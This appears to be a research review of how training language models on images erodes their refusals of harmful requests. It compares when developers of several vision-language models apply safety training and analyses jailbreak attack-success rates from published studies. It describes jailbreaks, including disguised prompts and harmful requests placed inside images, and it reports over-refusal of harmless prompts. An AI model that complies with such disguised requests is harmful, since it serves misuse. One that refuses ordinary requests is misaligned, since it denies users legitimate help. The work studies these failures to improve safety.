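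The 40,000 text-only conversations had a smaller effect. They raised the MME score from 1,469 to 1,511 and the score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended answers, from 30.7 to 31.1. Accuracy on GQA, another set of short-answer questions, stayed at 62.0%. Liu and colleagues also attribute the model's longer answers and part of its ability in other languages to these conversations. All the image instructions were in English, yet the larger LLaVA-1.5 scored 63.6 on a Chinese version of MMBench, compared with 56.7 for Qwen-VL-Chat, which was trained on Chinese image instructions.

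LLaVA-1.5 kept more than 98% of its performance when trained on a random half of the data mixture. Many of the examples are therefore redundant, at least for these benchmarks.

### How much of this comes from the images?

Most of the change in how the language model handles text comes from the text of the training examples. Tu and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on LLaVA's questions and answers without the images, and compared them with models trained on the complete data. The two groups scored similarly on text tests of truthfulness and ethics, with the models trained with images ahead by an average of 2.5 points. Tu and colleagues did not test whether the same holds for refusals. If it does, the loss of refusals could come mainly from the questions and answers rather than the images.

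Even training on questions about images may do little to make a model use the images. *V-GIFT* (2026) argues that a model can answer many instruction examples partly or fully from language alone. For instance, a model asked the colour of a fire hydrant can guess "red". Since the loss rewards a correct guess as much as a correct observation, the model can come to rely on guessing.

The researchers added examples that a model can't solve this way. In one task, they rotated an image at random by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked for the angle. In another, they converted a photograph to grey and asked which of several colours belonged at each marked point. In a third, they asked which point in one picture corresponded to a given point in another. They made these examples automatically, without human labelling.

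Adding 10% more examples of this kind to LLaVA-1.5's data, or 3% more to LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's, improved results on almost all tests that depend on close visual attention. Control runs with the same number of training steps ruled out extra training as the cause. The tasks worked better as part of instruction fine-tuning than as a separate stage before or after it. As of 2026, then, a small share of the data can still noticeably change a model's behavior, even when the model is stronger. That may hold for refusals as well as for attention to images.

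### How many refusals and harmful items?

The sources of LLaVA's data contain little that would teach a model to decline. When writing conversations, GPT-4 was instructed to include only questions it could answer with confidence. These could be about something absent from the picture, as long as the answer was definite. The examples it was given to imitate do include one hedged reply, which says it's unclear from the photograph whether a skier is skiing cross-country or downhill and then gives the more likely answer. The answers in the added datasets are words, letters, captions and coordinates. The ShareGPT conversations are the most likely to contain refusals, because ChatGPT wrote the replies and it sometimes refuses.

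Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zong and colleagues counted the refusals in the training data. The closest evidence comes from *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025). They gave the finished LLaVA-1.5 models 1,000 requests sampled from the 665,000 training examples and another 1,000 from LLaVA's earlier instruction data. The models answered 100% of the first set and 99.6% of the second, counting any response without a typical refusal phrase as an answer. This test doesn't count refusals in the data itself, but if they had been common there, the models would probably have reproduced some of them. Refusals are therefore probably rare, but there is no reliable figure for how rare.

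Zong and colleagues, who built the VLGuard safety dataset, ran the training data of LLaVA-1.5 through Llama-Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It flagged 247 examples as unsafe, or about one in 2,700. These include sexual content, insults aimed at religions and public figures, references to drug abuse, and jailbreak prompts in several languages. In one, a user asks for an article against celebrating Christmas and then for a more hostile version that insults the reader, and the assistant supplies both.

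The true number of harmful items could be higher. In another part of their study, Zong and colleagues found that Llama-Guard had labeled a fake product review safe, and a text classifier can't detect harm that appears only in an image. However, some of the examples Zong and colleagues print, such as a Serbian song whose narrator regrets his addiction, are crude or offensive but would not help anyone do harm. Even if the true number were ten times higher, harmful items would make up less than 0.4% of the data. They also can't fully explain the weaker refusals, since both Zong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found that safety still fell after they filtered such items out.

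The original LLaVA release included two filters to guard against misuse, one for users' text and one for uploaded images. Both work outside the model, so they don't change its own tendency to refuse.

### Does answering become a habit?

A model fine-tuned on a dataset in which nearly every request gets an answer may also learn to answer requests by default. Wang and colleagues call this a compliance bias.

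A model might follow a rule of answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, or a rule of answering everything. On a dataset of harmless requests with answers, both rules produce the same responses and therefore the same loss, so training can't favour the safer rule. The few harmful requests that are answered in LLaVA's data fit only the rule of answering everything.

A safety-trained language model starts out close to the safer rule. Each training example raises the probability of an opening such as "The image features". The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so other openings, including "I'm sorry", become less likely in total. This does no harm when the question is about a car park, since the model would not have refused anyway. But the model uses the same weights to respond to harmful requests, so the change may carry over to those responses, and almost nothing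 in the training data would counteract it.

Models do pick up habits of this kind from gaps in their data. The original LLaVA's tendency to say "yes" is one example. Another comes from VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs. Some of the questions can't be answered from the picture, and Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 replied "Unanswerable" to only 11.1% of those. When the prompt told it to give that reply if the information was insufficient, the figure rose to 67.8%. The model could often identify unanswerable questions but answered them by default, though part of the increase may have come from the prompt supplying the expected word.

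The most direct evidence comes from the audio model described in *Listen, Think, and Understand* (2023). GPT wrote its instruction data from text labels, much as it did for LLaVA. About 6.5% of the questions could not be answered from the information given. A model trained with these questions declined to answer 69.3% of unanswerable test questions. One trained without them still declined 51.9%, which the researchers attribute partly to the language model's earlier training.

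The compliance bias is still a hypothesis. Declining for lack of information is different from refusing a harmful request, and a model could stop doing one and still do the other. Any further training might also weaken refusals by disturbing the weights they depend on, whatever the answers contain. One test would be to add refusals to the instruction data while keeping the amount of training the same. If the bias is the main cause, a modest number of refusals should restore much of the lost safety, even if the refused requests are harmless.

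## At what point do developers do safety training?

Developers can train a VLM to refuse harmful requests before it learns to use images, while it learns, or afterwards. LLaVA-type models have no safety training beyond whatever their language model already had. Meta and Google DeepMind also trained VLMs for safety later. Some other developers don't disclose when they did safety training, or whether they did any.

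### Three possible orders

With inherited safety, the language model learns to refuse harmful requests while it is still a text-only chat model, and developers add vision without further safety training. The finished VLM refuses only if this behavior persists through the visual stages and extends to requests that include an image. With mixed safety training, developers include harmful requests and refusals in the data for the visual stages, usually the instruction data. With late safety training, they complete the visual stages and then train the model to refuse, using example answers, preference comparisons or both.

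Each order leads to different expectations:

| Order | Harmful requests in text | Harmful requests with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Same refusals as before if the language model was frozen, possibly fewer if it was trained | Refusals only as far as the text-based behaviour carries over |
| Mixed | Refusals should last if the safety examples include text-only requests | Refusals should improve if the examples include images |
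| Late | Refusals depend mainly on the final safety examples, less on what survived | The same, if those examples include images |

The content of the safety examples therefore matters as well as their timing. A developer could do thorough safety training at the end, but on text alone, and still release a model that complies with harmful requests when they appear inside a picture.

Timing also affects how concentrated the safety examples are. If a developer mixed 1,000 of them into LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples, they would make up 0.15% of the data, or about one example in every five batches of 128. In a separate stage at the end, the same 1,000 examples would fill eight batches by themselves. The separate stage should change refusals faster, but it could also make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests, because those batches contain no ordinary answers. Developers can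 reduce that risk by adding harmless requests to the late stage.

Mixed and late safety training could produce finished models with the same refusal rate, even if the rate changed differently during training. Refusals should stay fairly steady through the visual stages with mixed training, but with late training they may drop during those stages and recover at the end. Testing only the released model would not reveal that drop. Developers can also combine these approaches, for example by starting from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and finishing with more safety training. In that case, a high refusal rate in the finished model doesn't show which training produced it.

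### The starting model

A VLM can inherit the ability to refuse only if its language model already had it. Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *NVLM* that researchers commonly build VLMs on instruction-tuned language models, such as Vicuna, Llama 2 chat and Qwen2 Instruct, because many image tasks require following instructions. Dai and colleagues built their NVLM models on Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Many instruction-tuned models have had some safety training.

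They also tried two ways of keeping the language model's text skills. In NVLM-X, which uses cross-attention layers, they froze the language model throughout and accepted moderately lower performance on image tasks. In NVLM-D, which resembles LLaVA, they trained the language model but added high-quality text-only data to instruction fine-tuning. NVLM-D then scored 4.3 points higher than its base language model on average across text tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Another open VLM, InternVL2-Llama3-76B, scored 6.7 points lower than its own base model.

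Text-only data can evidently protect the skills it covers. If it included harmful requests and refusals, it might also protect the model's tendency to refuse, but mathematics and coding tests can't measure that.

Other developers start from a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained as a chat model. Such a model has learned little or no refusal behavior for the vision-language model to inherit.

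### Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision in September 2024, in versions with 11 and 90 billion weights. Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), describes a training process that starts from pretrained Llama 3.1 text models. The model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, gives the computing time for each stage in hours on one H100 processor.

| Stage | Data | 11B model | 90B model |
|---|---|---|---|
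| Pretraining | A large, noisy set of image-text pairs | 147,000 | 885,000 |
| Further pretraining | A smaller set of better pairs | 98,000 | 885,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 896 | 3,072 |
| Preference training | Ranked answers | 224 | 2,048 |

Meta used 6 billion image-text pairs in pretraining, roughly ten thousand times as many as LLaVA-1.5. It added what it calls "safety mitigation data" in post-training, which consists of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In the announcement, Meta doesn't specify how much of this data it used or whether the data included images. For both models, post-training took less than 0.5% of the total computing time, so late safety training can be a very small part of the whole process.

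Meta trained the image encoder and the new cross-attention layers during pretraining but kept the language model's weights fixed, so that the vision models could directly replace the Llama 3.1 text models. Meta's announcement is unclear about whether those weights also stayed fixed in post-training. Dai and colleagues describe the language models in Meta's earlier Llama 3 vision models as frozen during multimodal training.

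If Meta did the same here, the safety data could change only the encoder and the added layers. Llama 3.2 Vision would then inherit its refusals of text-only requests entirely from the text model. Its safety training for images would come late, and the added layers would have to learn to trigger refusals when there is an image. Meta would also have had to switch to the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 at some point, because the pretrained version had not been trained to refuse.

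Meta used another way to pass on a text model's behaviour when it added speech to Llama 3, as described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The developers trained a speech encoder and an adapter while keeping the language model frozen. To make some of the training data, they gave the language model transcripts of spoken prompts and recorded its responses. They then trained the encoder and adapter so that the model would respond to the spoken prompts in the same way. If the prompts included harmful requests, this method could carry refusals over to speech, and a similar method might work for images that contain text.

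Meta also released Llama Guard 3 11B Vision, a separate model that checks requests and responses. Meta's *Responsible AI* mentions safety evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and additional safeguards for images. The announcement compares Llama 3.2 Vision with Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on image understanding but has no image safety scores.

### Qwen3-VL

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-VL in 2025. It builds on Qwen3 language models and has a much longer training process than LLaVA (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

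| Stage | Weights trained | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language alignment | Projector | 67 billion tokens |
| Multimodal pretraining | All | About 1 trillion tokens |
| Long-context pretraining | All | About 1 trillion tokens |
| Ultra-long-context adaptation | All | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Not specified | About 1.2 million examples, a third of them text-only |
| Distillation | Language model | Text-only, amount not given |
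| Reinforcement learning | Not specified | About 30,000 reasoning queries, plus general tasks |

In distillation, a model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. The Qwen team used it mainly to improve the smaller models' reasoning.

The report has no stage for safety training. The team did filter its data, removing some harmful web documents, as well as question-answer pairs that might generate harmful content. But filtering does not add examples of refusals, and safety still fell when Zong and colleagues filtered LLaVA-1.5's data. The reinforcement learning stage includes "preference alignment", but the stated goals are helpfulness, factual accuracy and appropriate style.

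The word "alignment" can be misleading in such reports. It appears in the name of Qwen3-VL's first stage, where it means fitting image vectors to the language model. The benchmark tables use it as a heading for tests of whether a model follows instructions and whether it makes false statements about images. Neither use refers to refusing harmful requests, and the tables contain no safety tests.

The Qwen team compared the largest Qwen3-VL with a text-only Qwen3 model of the same size on 17 text tests. The VLM did better on 5 and worse on 12, with most differences under 4 points. For example, it scored 81.8 to the text-only model's 83.0 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but 74.7 to 70.3 on a mathematics competition. Testing both models on harmful requests would show whether they also refuse about equally often.

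The finished Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97% of direct harmful text requests in tests by Li and colleagues. This behavior may have carried over from Qwen3 or come from safety data that the Qwen team did not disclose. Distillation could also have restored it, if the stronger model refused harmful requests in the training data. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without results from the intermediate stages.

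### InternVL3.5

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, describe a family of open models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They connect a vision encoder to a language model from the Qwen3 or GPT-OSS series and train the combination in three stages:

1. Pretraining changes all the weights, using 116 million samples or about 250 billion tokens. There is about one part text-only data to 2.5 parts multimodal data.
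2. Supervised fine-tuning uses 56 million samples or about 130 billion tokens, with a ratio of about 1 to 3.5.
3. Reinforcement learning starts with about 200,000 pairs of responses and continues with about 70,000 queries.

Because the language model's weights change from the start of this process, any loss of refusals could begin during pretraining, earlier than in LLaVA. The large share of text-only data is meant to keep the model from forgetting its language skills. As with NVLM-D, this data might also protect refusals if it included them, but Wang, Gao and colleagues name no safety data in any stage. They also list the starting language models only by series and size, so it is unclear how much safety training those models had.

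The reinforcement learning stage includes DPO, a form of preference training, in its loss. Here the aim is better reasoning, though other developers use DPO for safety. The researchers selected 70,000 queries that the model had answered correctly 20 to 80% of the time, a criterion that suits mathematics problems much better than harmful requests. The evaluations cover topics from mathematics and document reading to hallucination, but they do not test refusals. A preference stage at the end of training is therefore not evidence of late safety training.

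### Natively multimodal training

In natively multimodal training, a model learns from images and text together from early in pretraining, before developers train it as a chat assistant. Its main safety training therefore comes after it has learned to process images, and there is no earlier text-only chat model whose refusals could be lost.

For example, Google DeepMind pretrained Gemma 4, released in 2026, on web documents, code and images, with audio for some sizes, and then did instruction tuning. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't give the amount of data for either stage. Most sizes have a vision encoder, which stayed frozen. The 12-billion-weight model, which the team trained from scratch, has no vision encoder. It cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and maps each into the language model's input space with a single matrix of 35 million weights.

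The Gemma team filtered unsafe material out of the data for both stages and used "train-time mitigations" to fit the model to Google's safety policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The report doesn't specify what the mitigations were or when the team applied them during training. The instruction data included refusals, but their stated purpose was to reduce false statements, and a model can learn to admit ignorance without learning to decline harmful requests.

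Gemma 4's developers tested the models without external safety filters and report "minimal policy violations" for both text and image inputs at every model size. They also report better safety than in earlier Gemma models, with few unjustified refusals. This is weak evidence because they give no percentages and don't describe the test prompts. It is unclear whether the models did worse with images than with text, or whether the harmful content was in the images or only in the questions that came with them.

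Researchers can check whether a LLaVA-type model keeps its base model's safety by testing the language model before and after the visual training stages. That test doesn't work for Gemma 4 because the earlier version is a pretrained model that has not yet learned to refuse, so comparing it with the finished model would mostly measure what later training added. A more useful test is to give the finished model the same harmful request in text and in an image, and see whether it refuses both.

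Native training could help models refuse harmful content in images, since the same weights already process both text and images when safety training begins. However, if most of the safety examples are text, refusals may still depend on words. Li and colleagues found that refusals depended mainly on the text of the request in both native and adapted models. They tested only four native models, but the results suggest that early training on images isn't enough to make a model refuse harmful content in them.

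Developers don't all use "native" the same way. Wang, Gao and colleagues call InternVL3.5's pretraining native because it combines text and images, while Li and colleagues class the model as adapted because it starts from an existing language model. For questions about safety, it is more useful to know what the language model had learned before it was trained on images. The 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 had learned nothing, Llama 3.2 Vision had learned from general text, and only NVLM had already been trained as a chat assistant.

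In 2024, it was unclear whether native training produced better models. Dai and colleagues saw no clear evidence that it did, and Meta found that Llama 3 with a small video adapter was competitive with models that may have been native. Both adapted and native models are still in use, so the question of inherited safety still applies to only some new models.

### Which experiments test which order

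Most before-and-after studies test inherited safety. The models compared by Lee, Kim and colleagues and by Zong and colleagues had no safety training after stage two, so the results show how visual training can affect refusals when nobody tries to restore them. The large rise in attack success rate that Lee, Kim and colleagues measured on text is therefore not an estimate for Llama 3.2 Vision or Gemma 4, whose developers trained for safety later.

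Zong and colleagues also tested mixed and late safety training by adding safety examples during and after instruction fine-tuning. These experiments again used LLaVA-type models and much less data than Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5. A clean comparison of all three orders would use the same starting model, instruction data and safety examples, and vary only when the safety examples are added.

Tests of released models, such as those by Li and colleagues, measure how often the finished models refuse requests, but not when developers did the safety training. The results reflect every stage of training combined, including any that the developer has not disclosed.

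The experiments on inherited safety also apply to people who fine-tune a released model. Meta and Google DeepMind both publish model weights for this purpose. If a company fine-tunes Gemma 4 on harmless questions about pictures of its products, the new data could weaken the Gemma team's earlier safety training. Unless the company adds its own safety examples, its model depends on inherited safety, even though Gemma 4 did not.

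## How much of the language model's safety is lost?

Most published comparisons of a VLM with its base language model date from 2023 and 2024 and use LLaVA-type models, whose safety comes only from the base language model. Two of these comparisons used the same Llama 2 chat model as the base, and in both, visual training raised the share of harmful answers to direct text requests by 19 or 20 percentage points. One of the two also tested disguised requests, for which the share rose by 47 points.

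The total change has two parts:

(VLM with an image − base model on text) = (VLM on text − base model on text) + (VLM with an image − VLM on text)

Each term is the rate of harmful answers to the same set of requests. The first difference on the right comes from changed weights, and the second comes from the image, since the VLM's weights are the same in both conditions. A study that gives the VLM an image and the base model only text measures the sum, so it can't separate forgetting from the image's failure to trigger a refusal.

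### The first measurements

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) joined the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to a CLIP encoder and fine-tuned it for one pass over LLaVA's instruction data. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). After fine-tuning, the share of answers scoring 5 rose from 0% to 18.8%, and the average score from 1.05 to 1.95. They used the same system prompt before and after, so a change of prompt can't explain the result.

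If 62 answers scored 5 and the overall average was 1.95, the other 268 must have averaged about 1.2. The model therefore mostly either kept refusing or complied fully.

Fine-tuning on text alone did damage comparable to that of image data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two text-only instruction sets, the share of harmful answers rose to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. The gap between LLaVA's data and Alpaca is about nine answers out of 330, too few to rank them. Training on 100 deliberately harmful examples raised the share to 80.0%, so LLaVA's data removed only part of the model's safety training by comparison.

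A year later, Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared three released VLMs with chat models from the same families:

| VLM | Language model |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 13B |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-Chat 7B |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | InternLM2-Chat 7B |

The researchers used 40 questions about prohibited activities, such as how to spread fake news that incites violence. They asked each question once alone and once after each of four jailbreak prompts, which gives 200 requests. Each language model answered every request once. Each VLM answered every request twice, once with a blank white image and once with a related photograph from LLaVA's training data. The researchers labelled all 1,800 answers by hand.

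All three VLMs gave harmful answers more often than their language models. LLaVA's rate was 27.5 percentage points above Vicuna's with the jailbreak prompts and 6 points above it without them. The 6-point gap is weak evidence because it amounts to only two or three of the 40 questions. Labelling the answers also required judgement. On a sample of 100 answers, the annotators' agreement was 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers usually regard that level as just enough for tentative conclusions.

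A larger problem is that the VLMs always received an image. Pantazopoulos and colleagues used a blank one to simulate a text-only request, but a blank image can itself change how often a model refuses. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a LLaVA-1.5 model refused 61.8% of harmful requests sent as plain text and 29.3% of the same requests sent with a blank image. An effect this large could account for the whole gap between LLaVA and Vicuna. The study by Pantazopoulos and colleagues shows that the finished VLMs were less safe in use, but testing its explanation, that the models forgot how to refuse, requires requests without images.

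### Llama 2 chat before and after both stages

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 chat through the two LLaVA-1.5 stages on filtered data, then used the text classifier Llama Guard 3 to assess its answers to harmful requests.

| Test | What the figure counts | Llama 2 chat | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench (text) | Harmful answers | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| WildJailbreak (text) | Harmful answers | 10.9% | 58.1% |
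| Text average | Harmful answers | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench (images) | Harmful answers | – | 96.4% |
| SIUO (images) | Harmful answers | – | 96.0% |
| FigStep (images) | Harmful answers | – | 97.6% |
| Image average | Harmful answers | – | 96.2% |
| XSTest (harmless text) | Refusals | 68.0% | 19.6% |

The text average gives far more weight to WildJailbreak's disguised prompts (about 88%, judging by the figures) than to SORRY-Bench's direct requests. With equal weights, the average would have risen from about 9% to 42%. The headline figure of 54.4% therefore mostly measures resistance to jailbreaks.

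On direct requests, the model became four times as likely to give a harmful answer, but Llama Guard still judged nearly three quarters of its answers safe. The rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose by 19.7 points, close to the 18.8 points that Qi and colleagues measured with other prompts and another judge. The match is partly luck, but having two similar results makes a loss of roughly this size more credible for this base model and recipe.

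The image average of 96.2% has no Llama 2 chat equivalent, because that model can't take images. Subtracting its text figure of 10.4% would compare different requests as well as different models. The gap between the finished model's 54.4% on text and 96.2% on images doesn't isolate the effect of images either, because the image benchmarks contain different requests. Giving both models a written description of what each image shows would be a fairer comparison. This would be easy for FigStep, where the image contains a written request.

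The model became less safe, but it did not get worse overall at other text tasks. Lee and colleagues gave it seven text tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and languages other than English, and its average score was 51.4% both before and after. Accuracy on the trivia test rose from 55.7% to 58.6%, while accuracy on school mathematics fell from 17.8% to 16.3%.

A gap of four or five points between two versions of a model means little in these results, because it could come from repeating a run. In a separate experiment on freezing layers, the same paper lists the fully fine-tuned Llama 2 model with a text ASR of 58.6% instead of 54.4%, and with XSTest refusals of 25.1% instead of 19.6%.

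### Was the original model too cautious?

Llama 2 chat refused 68.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so some of its apparent safety may have been a general reluctance to answer. Visual training could have removed that reluctance without affecting the model's ability to recognise harm.

Vicuna was much less cautious than Llama 2 before this training. When Lee and colleagues repeated the training with the 7-billion-weight Vicuna, its text ASR rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, a slightly larger increase than for Llama 2. But its refusals of harmless prompts hardly changed, falling from 27.3% to 25.3%. A general drop in caution should have lowered refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

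Signal detection theory can roughly quantify the difference. If every answer that Llama Guard judged safe counts as a refusal, H is 100% minus the text ASR. F is the XSTest refusal rate.

| Base model | Separation d′ before | d′ after | Threshold c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat 7B | 0.79 | 0.75 | −0.86 | 0.48 |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.80 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.44 |

Llama 2's separation barely changes after training, but its threshold shifts a lot, as we would expect if the model had only become more willing to answer prompts of all kinds. Vicuna's threshold also shifts, but its separation falls by three quarters, which means it became much worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

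The Vicuna result is more reliable than the Llama 2 result, which depends on a starting figure of 68.0%. That figure is high compared with the 38% of full refusals that Röttger and colleagues counted for a Llama 2 chat model with its original system prompt. The scoring method may partly explain the difference. The main text of Lee and colleagues' paper describes a search for typical refusal phrases, which can count a helpful answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, while the appendix describes a check by GPT-4.

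For both models, most of the harmful prompts were disguised and the harmless ones were not. A model could still tell plain harmful questions from plain harmless ones and fail only when the harm is hidden in a story or role-play, so the fall in Vicuna's d′ may reflect weaker resistance to jailbreaks more than a failure to recognise harm. Either way, both models gave more harmful answers, and excessive caution beforehand does not explain Vicuna's increase.

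### Why image scores differ between studies

Lee and colleagues report ASRs of 96% to 98% on image benchmarks, but Yang and colleagues found much lower rates for a similar model. Yang's group tested LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, built on the 7-billion-weight Vicuna, and scored its answers with Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on people's ratings of harmful answers.

| | Lee and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
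|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2 chat 7B | Vicuna 7B |
| Training of the language model | All weights | LoRA |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3 8B | Beaver-dam-7B |
| MM-SafetyBench | 96.4% | 30.4% to 36.4% |
| FigStep | 97.6% | 59.0% |

The range for MM-SafetyBench covers three versions of its images: generated pictures, pictures of written words, and both together.

The base model is probably not the cause, since Lee and colleagues' Vicuna version had an average image ASR of 97.3%. The other possible causes are the judge, the use of LoRA and the details of the test, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The judge is a likely cause, because judges may differ on whether the legal and financial advice in MM-SafetyBench counts as harmful.

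The SIUO result also raises doubts about the higher figures. Llama Guard 3 received only the question and the answer, so it should have missed some of the failures, because the danger in SIUO depends on the image. Yet it marked 96.0% of the answers as unsafe. Almost every answer may have been openly dangerous, but Llama Guard 3 may also have marked some safe answers as unsafe.

Judges agree much more on whether a model refused. Zhang and colleagues had two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3 70B, label 85,927 answers with the same instructions, and the two models agreed on 95.3%. Their estimates of how much a blank image changed each VLM's behaviour had a correlation of 0.99. This is reassuring for before-and-after comparisons, where one judge scores both models and a consistent bias partly cancels out. Absolute levels from different studies still aren't comparable, especially when one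 study counts harmful answers and the other counts refusals.

Yang and colleagues list image-benchmark results for text-only Vicuna, which serve as a kind of baseline from before visual training. Its unsafe rate is 2.6% on MM-SafetyBench and 0.5% on FigStep, compared with at least 30% and 59% for the VLM. The 2.6% is identical for all three versions of the images, as expected if the model saw the same text each time. The baseline is informative only if that text includes the harmful request. If Vicuna received just the mild question that accompanies the image, it had little to refuse and little chance to do harm, so the low rate isn't evidence about its safety training.

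The choice of model matters as much as the choice of judge. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tested ten VLMs from 2024 with five kinds of jailbreak and counted refusals, so higher figures are better here. Four of the models show the range:

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | Visual role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 83.0% | 38.0% | 77.5% |
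| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.0% | 29.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 43.5% | 22.5% | 7.0% |

Even Qwen2-VL refused 43.5% of the MM-SafetyBench requests, whereas a model with an ASR of 96.4% could have refused at most 3.6%. The two Llama models, which share a design and a developer, had similar scores on MM-SafetyBench but differed by 75 points on role-play. An ASR near 96% therefore describes particular LLaVA-type models under a particular judge, not the failure rate of VLMs in general.

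### Does visual training make models more truthful and ethical?

Tu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that training on images improves a language model's truthfulness and ethics. They used two tests: TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats common misconceptions, and Ethics, which measures its knowledge of basic moral concepts. They removed the vision encoder and projector before testing, so their results reflect only changes in the language model's weights.

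Their finding that a visually trained Llama 2 beat Llama 2 chat compares two different models, since the first had no chat training. It shows what LLaVA's examples can add to such a model, but a developer who starts from a chat model needs to know what happens to that model. The results of full fine-tuning include both cases:

| Model | Ethics | TruthfulQA, written answers | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
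|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 50.4 → 59.1 | 27.5 → 29.4 | 34.1 → 35.8 |
| Vicuna (built from LLaMA) | 66.6 → 60.4 | 45.4 → 29.3 | 47.0 → 35.8 |
| Llama 2 | 45.8 → 65.4 | 32.3 → 31.5 | 38.9 → 40.2 |
| Llama 2 chat | 58.5 → 65.2 | 43.3 → 35.5 | 44.6 → 41.0 |

The gains are mainly in the models without chat training. Vicuna's scores fell on every test, with a drop of 16.1 points on written answers. Llama 2 chat lost 7.8 points on written answers and 3.6 on multiple choice, though it gained 6.7 on Ethics. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does little for models that are already instruction-trained.

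LLaMA and Vicuna scored 18 points apart on written answers before visual training and 0.1 apart after it. After training, they were level on multiple choice and 1.3 points apart on Ethics. The two Llama 2 models also ended close together, except on written answers, where the chat model kept a 4-point lead. Visual training seems to have replaced most of what Vicuna's chat training had contributed to these scores. This is consistent with forgetting, although the tests contain no harmful requests.

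The largest losses may overstate the change in truthfulness, because the score for written answers depends on how closely their wording matches reference answers. A change in style could lower that score even if the answers stayed as accurate. But the multiple-choice scores don't depend on the model's wording, and they also fell for both chat models.

Llama 2 chat's scores hardly changed with LoRA. Its ethics score rose by 0.1 points, its written-answer score rose by 1.2, and its multiple-choice score stayed at 44.6. But these scores don't show whether LoRA preserves refusals, and the LoRA version was also worse on image tasks.

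### Are newer models different?

Many recent VLMs refuse harmful text requests at high rates. Li and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 90.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zhang and colleagues measured 95.4% for InternVL3.5-8B and 99.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 61.8% for their LLaVA-1.5 model. But Mistral's Pixtral-12B, another recent model, refused only 48.2%.

Some of the improvement is extra caution. Qwen3.5-9B also refused 87.4% of the harmless requests, which the benchmark's developers chose because they sound risky. Its d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, is about 1.2, barely above the LLaVA-1.5 model's 1.1. InternVL3.5-8B refused 31.5% of the harmless requests and has a d′ of about 2.2, so it is better at telling the two kinds apart.

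None of these figures shows how much safety the models lost or kept, since neither study tested the base language models.

Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) does include a before-and-after comparison. Phi-4-Mini is a language model with 3.8 billion weights. To make Phi-4-Multimodal, which also takes images and speech, Microsoft froze the language model and added encoders, projectors and separate LoRA matrices for vision and speech. The vision LoRA matrices have 370 million weights. The instruction data for the visual stage included text-only and safety examples, so the comparison tests mixed safety training.

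| Text-only test | Phi-4-Mini | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 3.75% | 4% |
| Harmful answers with jailbreak prompts | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| Harmful answers, average of eight languages | 3.91% | 5.06% |
| Refusals of XSTest's harmful prompts | 93.5% | 92% |
| Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts | 20.8% | 26.4% |

For the first three rows, GPT-4o simulated a hostile user and judged the replies. The changes are much smaller than those in Llama 2 and Vicuna. On XSTest, Phi-4-Multimodal refused about three fewer of the 200 harmful prompts and 14 more of the 250 harmless ones, so it became slightly worse on both. The rate of harmful answers rose in all eight languages, most in Italian, from 2.25% to 4.75%. An increase in every language suggests a small real loss of safety, although the eight results are not independent if the prompts are translations of one another.

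Microsoft's design can switch the LoRA matrices on or off according to the type of input, so how much the table shows about visual training depends on whether they were on for text-only requests. If they were off, the weights were the same as Phi-4-Mini's, and the differences must come from sampling or the test settings. If they were on, the differences reflect the combined effect of visual training and safety examples, which was small.

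Microsoft also ran these tests itself, and a developer's figures can look very different from those of outside researchers. Lee and colleagues measured a text ASR of 85.5% for Phi-3-Vision, an earlier Microsoft VLM, on prompts that were mostly disguised. In Microsoft's own tests, the related Phi-3.5-Vision scored 9.1 out of 10 for safety on VLGuard, a benchmark that uses images. The models, prompts and scales all differ, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show that a single safety score is weak evidence of how safe a model is.

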